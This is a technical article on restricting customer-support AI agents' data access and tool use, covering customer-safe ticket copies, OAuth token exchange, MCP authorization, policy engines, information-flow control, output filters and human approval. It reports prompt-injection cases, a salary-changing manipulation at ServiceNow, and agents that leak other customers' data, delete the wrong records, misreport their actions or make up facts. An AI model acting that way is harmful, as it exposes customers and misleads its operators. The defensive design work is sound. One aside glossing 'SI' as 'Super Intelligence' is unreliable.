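A list of approved fields also follows the principle of fail-safe defaults. If somebody later adds a "Legal notes" field to the ticketing system, the program will ignore it, whereas a list of forbidden fields would let it through.

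The search index also has to be built from the copy. According to Lahjouji and Colaco, attackers can sometimes reconstruct a passage from the list of numbers that represents it in an index. An index of the full tickets would therefore still contain the secrets in another form.

The copy also leaves out information that particular customers are allowed to see. For example, Bramblewick Foods is allowed to see the export ticket's line about itself, but the copy omits that line, so the agent can't confirm to Bramblewick that engineers have linked its failures to this fault.

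Atlassian takes a similar approach in its own support chat, which answers from the company's documentation and from bugs and feature suggestions on its public issue tracker. People write on a public tracker knowing that customers will read it, so nobody has to decide afterwards what is safe to share. But engineers probably put their frankest and most useful notes elsewhere, so the chat can't use them. The chat also ignores content that users post on Atlassian's websites, such as comments in its community forum, which gives strangers fewer places to plant instructions. Atlassian doesn't specify whether this covers customers' comments on the tracker.

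### Filtering before the model reads

A company can also leave the tickets where they are and filter each search result before it reaches the agent. For example, when the agent searches for tickets about large exports, the company's code runs the search through an account that can read everything. The code then removes the tickets and fields that this customer may not see, and adds the rest to the model's context. An ordinary customer's agent receives two fields of the export ticket, and Bramblewick's receives three. Each agent receives every field its customer may see and no others, so the exposure is zero for both. If the company instead told the model not to disclose the other eight fields, the exposure would still be eight.

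The account behind the filter can still read all 40,000 fields. If the filter is missing, as Linear's was for an hour in March 2026, the number of fields exposed to an ordinary customer rises from zero to 34,000. A broken search of the customer-safe copy could return only what the copy contains.

The code also has to exclude fields that the customer may not see before it searches. If it searches the full tickets and removes those fields afterwards, a customer who asks about "Bramblewick" gets back the export ticket with Bramblewick's name removed, and can easily guess that the ticket mentions Bramblewick.

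### Two customers with the same name

A filter can work correctly and still return the wrong customer's records. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (November 2026) tested this in a simulated online shop where agents cancel, return and change orders. The shop's search tool takes a name and zip code and returns the first customer who matches. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code, then gave 87 tasks to 13 models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and gpt-oss-120b.

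When the tool returned the other customer first, the agents changed the wrong account in 23% of conversations. The rate was 26% when the simulated customer would give a street address if asked. The researchers compared several tools using customers who could give their street. The results below are shares of conversations.

| What the tool returned | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Named the other customer's street | Completed the task |
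|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only match (no second customer) | – | – | – | 66.0% |
| First match, which was the other customer | 25.8% | 92.0% | 28.1% | 11.8% |
| First match, which was the right customer | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 65.0% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 11.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with house numbers partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Nothing until the customer's street matched | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

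Returning every match prevented most of the wrong changes, but many agents then opened both customers' profiles to tell them apart and repeated some of what they found. Hiding part of the house number led to a different leak, because agents asked customers to choose between addresses such as "7** Park Avenue" and "2** Elm Street".

In the last arrangement, the server itself compared the street and returned an account only if it matched. The zeros follow from this design when the customer is honest, so the experiment's new finding is that the check did not reduce the number of completed tasks.

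Newer models also changed the wrong account when using the original tool. Claude Opus 5.5 did so 11 times in 40 conversations, and GPT-6.1 sol 7 times in 40. Neither did so when the tool returned every match, but Claude Opus 5.5 then completed only 2 of the 40 tasks and GPT-6.1 sol only 9, mostly because they kept asking for an email address that the customer didn't have.

A separate experiment shows why better models don't solve the problem. The researchers gave agents tasks such as cancelling a passenger's flight reservation when two reservations matched the passenger's name. Agents using 36 earlier models went ahead in 79% of runs when the search returned only the first match, 54% when it also gave a count of two, and 20% when it listed both. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 Astra never went ahead when they had the count or the list, but they did in at least 93% of runs when nothing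 pointed to a second reservation.

The researchers also prove that if a search returns the same result whether one record matches or two, no agent can be more careful when two match before it asks the customer a question. Instructions can only make it more careful in both cases. In the shop, adding a warning that other customers might match and a rule against relying on name and zip code alone cut the two newest models' completed tasks from 67 of 80 to 2 of 80, although no second customer existed in those runs.

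Search tools that return only the first of several matching records are probably uncommon. The researchers surveyed 418 search tools and found only four that clearly did this. Incomplete results are more common. Among tools for real services that limit how many records they return, 40% gave no sign that there were more, usually because the connecting code had dropped a notice from the underlying system. If such a tool returns ten tickets and the workaround is in the eleventh, an agent searching the backlog could tell a customer that no workaround exists.

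A matching street doesn't prove who somebody is, since a neighbour also knows it. The study therefore also recommends proper authentication, which a login can provide.

### Acting with the customer's rights

With delegated access, the agent uses the rights of the person it serves instead of its own. Companies usually set this up with OAuth, a standard that lets an app use someone's account without learning their password. The app presents an access token, a piece of data that shows what its holder may do. An authorization server, run by the company or an outside provider, issues the tokens.

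When a customer logs in before opening the support chat, the login produces a token that covers everything the customer may do in the product, which is far more than the agent needs to look up a failed export. The agent's software sends this token to the authorization server and requests a narrower one, a step called token exchange. The server checks that this agent may act for this customer, then issues the new token.

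| | Token from the login | Token after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Account 4417 | Account 4417 |
| Who is acting | The customer | The support agent, for the customer |
| Where it works | The whole product | The export service |
| What it allows | Anything the customer may do | Reading exports |
| When it expires | After eight hours | After five minutes |

The export service reads the account number from the token and returns only that account's exports. If the export queue holds 20 fields for each of 500 customers, a service account that can read the whole queue exposes 9,980 fields belonging to other customers. The exchanged token exposes none of them. The account number has to come from the token because an agent that takes it from the conversation could accept a customer's false claim to work for Bramblewick.

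Atlassian's support chat moved towards this arrangement during 2025. In March, Atlassian said the chat had no access to customers' product data or personal data. By November, the company had dropped both statements, and the chat could perform some actions in a customer's products, such as fixing missing email notifications. A customer who is allowed to file support tickets can give the chat access for one action, which the customer confirms. The chat has the same privileges as that customer during the action and loses access afterwards. This is Atlassian's description of the design, and it doesn't show how well the limits hold under attack.

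### What MCP requires

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes using tokens optional. A tool server that does use them over the web must accept only tokens meant for that server, and the agent's software must name the server when it requests a token. A token for the export service therefore shouldn't work at the billing service. MCP's token rules last changed in July 2026.

The software should also request only the rights it needs. If a later request needs more, the server should refuse it and list the missing rights. The software can then ask for a new token that combines the old rights with the new ones, so a long conversation can end with a broader token than it started with. In a support chat, a company could avoid this by having the agent stop and call support staff instead of asking for more rights.

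Permissions in MCP usually describe a kind of access, such as "files:read", but don't specify whose files, so the tool server has to use the customer's identity to pick the right records.

The main gap comes one step later, when the tool server that the support agent calls fetches tickets from a service such as Linear. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the tool server from passing the agent's token to Linear. The server must use a separate token issued by Linear's authorization server, but the rule doesn't require that token to be limited to the customer's permissions. The tool server can therefore follow the rule and still use a service account that reads every ticket. This recreates the confused deputy problem inside the tool server, where the agent can't see it.

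tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a blog post from May, complains that the standard leaves this part to whoever builds the server, and mentions an open request for MCP to support token exchange here explicitly. The July revision kept the ban on passing tokens on.

An extension to MCP uses token exchange, but for employees. MLOps Community describes how an employee's software exchanges the proof of identity from their company login for a grant that works with one tool server, then exchanges that grant for an access token. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, this lets an organisation's login system control who may use which server. This suits an agent used by support staff, but customers aren't normally in the company's staff directory.

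### A customer with no account in the backlog

Delegated access works for exports and invoices because the customer already has rights to some of them. But the customer usually has no account in Jira or Linear, so if the agent requests the export ticket with the customer's rights, the ticketing system denies the request. No ticket data is exposed, but the agent can't answer the customer's question or even offer the workaround.

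The company could create a guest account for every customer, but ticketing systems mostly grant access by project or ticket rather than by field. A guest who can open the export ticket might see the root cause and the comments along with the workaround.

Another option is a small service between the agent and the backlog that reads the customer's identity from the token and decides which fields to return. This is the filter described earlier, but it identifies the customer more reliably. The service still needs an account that can read every ticket, because the ticketing system has no access rules for customers.

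The best choice for most companies is probably to combine a customer-safe copy of the tickets with delegated access to the customer's own records. The agent gets the workaround from the copy and the list of failed exports from the export service. Bramblewick's agent can then see Bramblewick's failed exports without reading the ticket field that names the company.

### NIST's work on agent identity

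The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on guidance about how agents should identify themselves and receive access. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project to test existing standards such as OAuth and MCP on agents inside organisations. The project leaves public-facing agents for a possible later stage and excludes systems that only retrieve documents to answer questions, so it doesn't yet cover much of what support agents do.

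Two of the paper's questions to the public apply directly to support agents. One is how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. The other is how to determine whether a user may see an answer that an agent assembled from several sources, even if each source is permitted.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's description of a conference session. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August post that draws on those responses, recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to the person or system that operates it, instead of letting it use someone's password. It also recommends short-lived tokens with narrow rights. Anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it, so the post suggests tokens that work only for a sender that can prove it has a matching key. The post also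 mentions newer standards for more detailed permissions and for narrowing rights as one agent passes work to another, which could help with the gap in MCP.

NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens in September, and Booth (2026) continued the series of posts in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The agent project was still collecting comments in November, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a page by NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.) A company connecting a support agent now will have to design its own rules for customers' access.

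### Separate agents for customers and staff

Support staff still need the other eight fields. They need the root cause to judge whether a customer's problem comes from the same fault, and the planned date to decide how urgently to look for another remedy. A company can give them a separate agent that reads the full backlog, while the customer-facing agent reads only the copy. If support staff may see all ten fields of the export ticket, the exposure is zero for both agents. When a customer needs more than the copy contains, the customer-facing agent hands the conversation to support staff, who consult their own agent and decide what to pass on.

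Separating the customer-facing agent from the staff agent works only if they share no login, search index or memory. The separation also fails if the customer-facing agent can query the staff agent, because it can then obtain anything the staff agent will disclose. AppOmni showed this in ServiceNow.

The table compares the arrangements. The exposure shown is for an ordinary customer, and the last column counts the fields of the export ticket that Bramblewick is allowed to see but its agent can't read.

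| Arrangement | Exposure in the export ticket | Exposure in the whole backlog | Fields missing for Bramblewick |
|---|---|---|---|
| One service account that reads everything | 8 | 34,000 | 0 |
| Customer-safe copy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Filter on the live backlog | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Customer's own rights, with no account in the backlog | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Separate agents, with the copy for customers | 0 | 0 | 1 |
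| Separate agents, but the customer's can question the staff's | 8 | 34,000 | 0 |

GitLab's rules for support staff, *Using AI in Support*, sort data by which AI tools may read it. Customers' personal details, credentials, sensitive logs and ticket attachments are "Red" and may go only into GitLab Duo, the company's own AI product. Internal documentation and anonymised examples are "Orange" and may go into any approved tool, including Claude, Gemini and the search assistant Glean. Staff must treat data as Red when unsure, and must remove customers' names and account identifiers before using any tool other than Duo.

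GitLab also forbids staff to send customers replies written entirely by AI. Staff must write the answer first and may then use AI to improve its wording. A person therefore decides what to disclose, but GitLab loses most of the time savings a customer-facing agent would bring.

Even GitLab's short set of rules is hard to apply consistently. The guide classifies full ticket content as Red and lists Duo as the only tool approved for it, but also recommends Glean for summarising long Zendesk tickets because Glean can read them directly. Unless the company's other policies make an exception for Glean, an employee who follows this recommendation would break the rule.

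A separate staff agent is also vulnerable to prompt injection because it reads tickets that contain customers' words, as Cursor did in Zenity's tests. If it follows instructions in those tickets, it could expose more internal data than the customer-facing agent could.

### What narrower access costs

The zeros in the table are correct only if every label is right. If 1% of the 6,000 approved fields contain something they shouldn't, the customer-safe copy has 60 harmful fields, but the exposure count will still be zero because it is calculated from the same labels.

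Such errors are most likely in free text. The summary of the export ticket is fit to publish, but an engineer could just as easily have written "Exports time out for Bramblewick". Software can find many passwords and access keys by their format, but it is much worse at spotting that "the frozen-food client in Leeds" identifies a customer.

The company could have someone write a public summary and workaround for each suitable ticket. At two minutes each, 3,000 tickets would take 100 hours, plus time for later changes. A language model could write the drafts, but somebody would still have to check them, because agents handled public vulnerability reports poorly in the tests by Singapore and South Korea.

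A copy also goes out of date. If the program updates it once a day, a change takes 12 hours on average to appear. This delay rarely matters for a new summary, but if an engineer discovers that splitting exports by date silently loses rows and deletes that workaround from the ticket, the agent will keep recommending it until the next update. The company can reduce this risk by removing withdrawn text from the copy immediately and adding new text once a day.

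Less information also makes the agent less useful. A customer who asks when a fix will arrive won't get a date, and the agent can't use the date to decide whether to involve support staff. An agent that lacks the facts may also make them up, as Cursor's support agent did. One remedy is to add a few simple fields written for customers, such as "Known fault, no date promised". The company could also add a field that stops the agent from offering an upgrade to solve a fault that engineers are about to fix. The agent wouldn't need to know the date, though a customer who noticed the missing offer might guess that a fix was close.

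Customers can still work out forbidden facts from permitted ones. To prevent this, Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control, which labels every piece of data and applies that label to anything made from it. If an agent combined the public workaround with the confidential root cause, the result would be confidential and the software would block it. But any part of a language model's reply may draw on everything in its context, so a cautious system might have to treat the whole reply as confidential and block the workaround too. The method also can't help when customers infer a forbidden fact from public data alone, such as the ticket's summary and the price list.

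Withdrawing information can reveal something. Suppose the export ticket is in the customer-safe copy on Monday, and on Tuesday an engineer adds the note about download links that open without a login. A cautious rule would then remove the whole ticket because it describes an open vulnerability. If the agent gave a customer the workaround on Monday and says on Tuesday that exports have no known fault, the customer has reason to wonder what changed.

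## Limiting what the agent can do

A support agent that reads only publishable text can still do harm if it has the wrong tools. In the export example, the agent deleted Bramblewick's exports along with the customer's own. A filtered copy of the backlog would not have prevented this, but tool permissions could have, because they limit which tools the agent may call, with what arguments and with whose approval.

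OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, calls the underlying problem "excessive agency" and divides it into too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. A support agent that only answers questions about known bugs has too many functions if its connection to Linear includes tools for editing tickets. It has too many permissions if its login gives it access to every customer's exports, and too much autonomy if it can delete an export without a person's approval.

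*ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) reports that ServiceNow's own team talked an AI agent into changing employees' salaries during an internal security test in 2025. The agent was meant to handle routine HR requests, but it also had a function for writing to the salary database, and nothing stopped it from using it when somebody asked in the right way.

This second-hand account draws on an interview that Pat Casey, ServiceNow's chief technology officer, gave to Analytics India Magazine. It omits what the testers typed, how many attempts they needed and whether the salaries were real. The remedy doesn't depend on those details, because no message can make an agent use a function it doesn't have. An agent that could only read leave balances couldn't have changed anyone's pay.

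### A policy for the export agent

A company can write the agent's limits as rules that ordinary code checks before any tool call runs. The invented policy below applies to a chat with the customer who holds account 4417. The code takes the account number from the login, not from the conversation.

| Tool | Permitted arguments | Who must agree first |
|---|---|---|
| Search known faults | Any search words, in the customer-safe copy only | Nobody |
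| List exports | Account 4417 | Nobody |
| Cancel an export | Account 4417, one export from its list of stuck exports | The customer |
| File a bug report | Account 4417, the customer's description of the fault | The customer |
| Give a credit | Account 4417, at most $50 | Support staff |
| Hand over to support staff | This conversation | Nobody |
| Pass a question to sales | Account 4417, the customer's question only | The customer |
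| Any other tool | None | Always blocked |

The agent may send data to the customer's chat window, the engineers' bug queue, the support queue and the sales queue. It has no tool for sending email or opening web addresses. The rules name individual tools because turning off a feature can leave a related tool active, as happened with Rovo's web search.

Suppose account 4417 has two stuck exports, numbered 201 and 202, and the customer asks the agent to clear 201. The agent requests the cancel tool for export 201 on account 4417. The code finds the rule for that tool, checks that the account matches the login and that 201 is on the account's list, and shows the customer a button labelled "Cancel export 201". When the customer presses the button, the code runs the cancel tool.

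Suppose the agent requests the same tool with account 4417 and export 388, which belongs to Bramblewick. The account number is allowed, but export 388 isn't on the list, so no rule permits the call and the code blocks it. A rule that checked only the account number would have let the call through. If the export service then looked up exports by number alone, Bramblewick would have lost its export. Delegated access would catch the same mistake inside the export service, which is a good reason to use it alongside the rules.

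The code should write the confirmation button's label from the call's arguments, because agents sometimes misreport their own actions and a customer who reads "I'll tidy up the queue" can't tell what they are approving. Confirmation protects customers only from the agent's mistakes. Somebody who wanted to delete Bramblewick's exports would press the button, so the code has to check the arguments first.

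### Checking each call against rules

A policy engine is software that applies such rules to every tool call. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe one in which each rule allows or forbids a tool under stated conditions on its arguments. When the agent requests a call, the engine goes through four steps:

1. It collects the rules for that tool.
2. It tests the rules that forbid calls, then the rules that allow them.
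3. It follows the first rule whose conditions match.
4. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.

The engine then returns an error that explains the refusal, so the agent can try something else. No language model takes part in the decision, and a persuasive message can't change it.

However, a language model writes many of the rules. It reads the user's request, drafts a policy for that task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A new policy takes effect automatically only if it permits no call that the old one blocked. A solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas hold, checks this. For example, once the agent has listed the stuck exports, an update could narrow the cancel tool from any export on the account to exports 201 and 202. An update that added the credit tool would need approval.

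Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, travel, banking and Slack tasks while an attacker plants instructions in the data it reads. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent. The test automatically approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. On another benchmark, ASB, the share of successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining successful attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones.

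These results depend on the user being honest and the attacker reaching the agent only through planted text. That assumption fails for a public support chat. If a customer asks the agent to delete every export in the queue, a model that writes rules based on the request may allow it.

The company should therefore write the outer limits itself. Progent supports fixed rules that take priority over the drafted ones, but the drafted rules still apply to any call the fixed rules don't cover. To protect other customers' exports, the company would have to explicitly forbid calls that access them or switch off the drafting.

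In tests of later systems, the rules kept agents from completing a few tasks. With the policy engine described in *Sapien* (2026), an agent completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than it did with no policy, depending on the model. With a plain list of permitted tools, it completed at most two fewer, though the list did worse than Sapien on a benchmark with longer tasks. Sapien's policies mostly blocked valid work because the model that wrote them couldn't see the data and made wrong assumptions about it, or left out a tool the agent needed for reading. A company's own staff can make the same error. If old exports have numbers in a different format, a rule written for the new format will stop customers from cancelling those exports.

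*Soteria* (2026) reports that turning the written policies of simulated airline and retail service desks into formal rules took only a few hours per desk, with software drafting the rules and people checking them. Auditing the results still turned up rules to correct and missing ones to add. A company should expect to find similar errors by reading its agent's logs, and to recheck the rules whenever it adds a tool.

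Putting the policy in the prompt would be easier than enforcing it separately, but even a good model sometimes breaks it. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 in scenarios designed to cause violations. The agent made forbidden calls in over 98% of them when it didn't know the policy, and in 13% to 15% when the prompt included it. A separate model trained to judge each call let about 8% through, while an existing guard model, PolicyGuard-4B, let through 28% to 33%. The comparison slightly favours the agent, because it could revise its plans while the guards judged fixed proposals. Violations in about one in seven scenarios are far too many for a tool that deletes data, and a fixed rule on export numbers would avoid this kind of error.

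### Following the data

A policy engine of this kind can detect that the agent is trying to send a reply to account 4417, but not whether the reply draws on the line about Bramblewick. Information-flow control can detect that too, because its labels follow the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues built a system on this idea at Microsoft, called FIDES, and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

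One kind of label lists who may read a piece of data. When the agent combines two pieces, only people who may read both may read the result:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Every customer may read the workaround in the export ticket, but only Bramblewick and the company's staff may read the line about Bramblewick. Only they may therefore read a reply based on both. Account 4417 is neither, so the code blocks the reply, even if it doesn't mention Bramblewick.

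Another label lists who could have written or influenced the data. Here the lists add up:

writers(x and y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) states that "unsafe behavior can arise from influence, not content alone." A company could require that everyone who influenced an action on an account be the account's owner or a member of the company's staff. Under this rule, if a Bramblewick employee had planted an instruction in the ticket, an agent that read it while helping account 4417 could not cancel that customer's exports.

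Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example of how data could leak without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer his unread emails. Priya has sent him early sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. An agent that reads both emails might pass the figures on to Marco. Each email has a list of permitted readers, {Alex, Priya} for Priya's and {Alex, Marco} for Marco's. Only Alex is on both lists, so the agent can't send Marco a reply without asking Alex first.

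The same rule soon blocks harmless replies too, including one that gives the workaround. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the general problem "label explosion", in which labels accumulate until they no longer distinguish anything.

FIDES reduces the problem by keeping some data out of the model's context:

1. Each tool labels its results, field by field if necessary.
2. If a field's label is stricter than that of the conversation so far, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
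3. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have an isolated model with no tools answer a question about it.
4. Before each tool call, code compares the labels on the call and its arguments with that tool's policy, then runs or blocks the call.

The isolated model's answer goes into a new variable. The company can restrict the answer to yes or no and let the agent see it, which leaves little room for a planted instruction. This also limits what each answer discloses, but a customer could combine several answers. A customer who could get yes-or-no answers about the planned fix date would need only nine to find the exact day in a given year, because nine answers can distinguish 512 (2⁹) dates.

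CaMeL, another system, plans the agent's steps from the user's request before the agent reads any outside data, so planted text can't change which steps the agent takes. Both systems build on a pattern proposed by Willison, which gives tools to one model and has a second model, without tools, read all the untrusted text. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) loosens that pattern by letting the second model use tools too, as long as the labels on what it has read permit the call.

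FIDES needs two changes before it suits a support chat. It treats the user's messages as trusted, but a company can't trust messages from the public. It also normally checks tool calls but not replies to the user, on the assumption that the user may see whatever the agent has read. In a support chat, replies are the main way secrets can leak. Costa and colleagues point out that the same check can run on every output, which a support agent would need.

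The FIDES tests used AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The percentages are shares of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the last column gives the number of successful attacks in a separate run.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent, labels checked | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
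| FIDES, labels checked | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Some of the tasks that failed because of the checks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy was meant to stop.

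The counts of zero successful attacks show only that the checks work when the labels are right. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that any attack in the benchmark used, but a company has to choose its labels without knowing where attacks will come from. The counts also leave out attacks that only changed the agent's wording.

Newer work suggests that much of the drop in completed tasks comes from the choice of rule. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) ran AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent under FIDES's policy and under one based on where each piece of data came from. The agent completed 33.2% of tasks under FIDES's policy and 62.5% under the other. GPT-4o is an old model, and the standard agent probably lacked FIDES's variables, so both figures may understate what a current system could do. Still, a company would lose far fewer tasks with a policy engine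 like Sapien than with either of these policies, and should probably start with such an engine.

Labels also don't stop customers from drawing conclusions from the agent's actions, such as when it hands a chat to support staff. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean banning almost every outward action once the agent has read anything confidential.

The technology is only starting to reach products. Microsoft offers FIDES as an add-on in its Agent Framework, and GitHub's command-line coding assistant has experimental support for labels. GitHub's MCP server can label content from private code repositories as "private" and "trusted". Applying the same rule to a company's backlog would be a mistake, because private tickets contain text from customers, and Cursor obeyed that kind of text in Zenity's tests.

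### Filtering replies

An output filter checks each reply before the customer sees it and can block or edit it. It is easy to add and good at finding fixed patterns, such as customer names from a list. In El Yagoubi and colleagues' tests, a filter stopped nearly all leaks in final answers but did little to stop leaks in internal messages.

Paraphrases are harder to filter. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) points out that a filter checks only the outgoing text, while a system that tracks the source records can also catch a paraphrase or a coded reference. Filters also act too late to prevent harm from the agent's tool calls.

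False alarms limit how strict a filter can be. Suppose 200 of 50,000 conversations a month contain a leak, and the filter catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of harmless conversations. It would catch 190 leaks, miss 10, and flag 498 harmless conversations. If support staff review every flag, nearly three in four of the conversations they review will be harmless.

Filters on incoming text have a similar weakness. Atlassian's *AI agent guardrails and safety in Jira* says that the company screens what its Rovo agents read for planted instructions, but acknowledges that no filter catches everything. Atlassian relies on limited access, human approval and records of each action to contain any instructions that get through. Jira's permissions cover only the agent's access to Jira, so a company has to restrict the agent's other tools separately.

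### Asking a person

Human reviewers can catch problems that no rule covers. A support worker might notice that a customer has asked for the same credit three times under different names. When Shi and colleagues had a person review Progent's starting policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. But they assumed a careful reviewer who would never permit payments to arbitrary recipients.

Human reviewers get tired. Microsoft writes that approval "scales poorly, erodes vigilance", though it gives no measurements. Zenity Labs made a similar observation about developers who let Cursor run without asking for approval. Paul Fipps, a ServiceNow executive, has said that some clients "can't rely on humans" to keep agents in check (Burleigh, 2026, *Top ServiceNow exec on clients delivering ‘life-changing’ results with AI agents*). ServiceNow sells software that monitors agents, so it has an interest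 in that view. Casey, its technology chief, still wants a person to approve high-stakes actions.

The number of requests staff have to review probably matters most. Suppose they review 5,000 agent actions a month and ten are harmful. At a minute each, this takes 83 hours, and a reviewer who approves everything without reading is right 99.8% of the time. If fixed rules settle most cases and leave 300 requests that include the same ten, the work takes five hours and one request in 30 is harmful, so the reviewer has much more reason to stay alert.

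Atlassian recommends matching the control to the risk, so that low-risk work runs automatically, medium-risk work triggers a notice and irreversible work waits for approval. Progent needed approval for only 6% of its policy updates, because the rest added no permissions. Microsoft suggests that approval requests show reviewers where untrusted data came from, or who would see the information for the first time. A reviewer is more likely to approve "Send this reply?" without checking than "This reply uses a note about Bramblewick and will go to account 4417", which includes the details to check.

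The table compares the controls on four events from the export example, assuming the agent can still read the full ticket and cancel any export.

| Control | Names Bramblewick | Describes Bramblewick without naming it | Deletes Bramblewick's exports | Pitches Enterprise from the public price list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on tool calls | Missed | Missed | Blocked | Missed |
| Labels, with replies checked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Missed |
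| Filter on replies | Blocked if the name is on its list | Often missed | Missed | Caught only if it looks for sales talk |
| Staff approval of deletions | Missed | Missed | Blocked if the reviewer notices | Missed |

### What permissions can do about selling

Permissions can stop a support agent from completing a sale. The export agent's policy includes no tool for writing quotes, giving discounts, changing plans or placing orders, so the agent can't move a customer to Enterprise however the conversation goes. This also protects the company, since a customer who talks the agent into promising a 90% discount still can't get it to place an order at that price.

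Some customers want to hear about other plans, so the policy includes a tool that passes a question to sales once the customer agrees. The tool sends the account number and the question, for example "Would Enterprise let us export 200,000 rows at once?", but not the ticket or the rest of the chat. A separate agent or a salesperson then answers from public product information. Answering in a new conversation also keeps sales talk out of the support agent's history, where it might influence later replies.

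The company should also limit how often the agent can use this tool. An agent could follow the consent rule and still wear customers down by showing the consent button after every answer. A policy engine that tracks earlier calls could permit one offer per conversation, or none until the customer asks about plans.

None of this stops the agent from writing "I recommend upgrading," because the agent has to be able to send text. Shi and colleagues say that Progent does not cover attacks on an agent's wording or attacks that get it to favour one valid product over another. They removed two AgentDojo tasks of the second kind, in which the attacker steered the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also lists the lack of protection for text as one of Progent's main limits.

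Labels would block a sales pitch that draws on confidential information, such as the ticket's plan note, but not one that uses only the public price list. A filter could look for words such as "Enterprise" and "upgrade", but it would also stop the agent from telling a customer to upgrade their browser. A model that judges whether a reply is a sales pitch would make fewer such mistakes but would miss some pitches.

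Withholding a tool doesn't stop the agent from promising what the tool would have done. An agent that can't apply discounts can still tell a customer that one will appear on the next invoice. Air Canada ended up paying for what its chatbot had said, even though the chatbot hadn't issued a refund.
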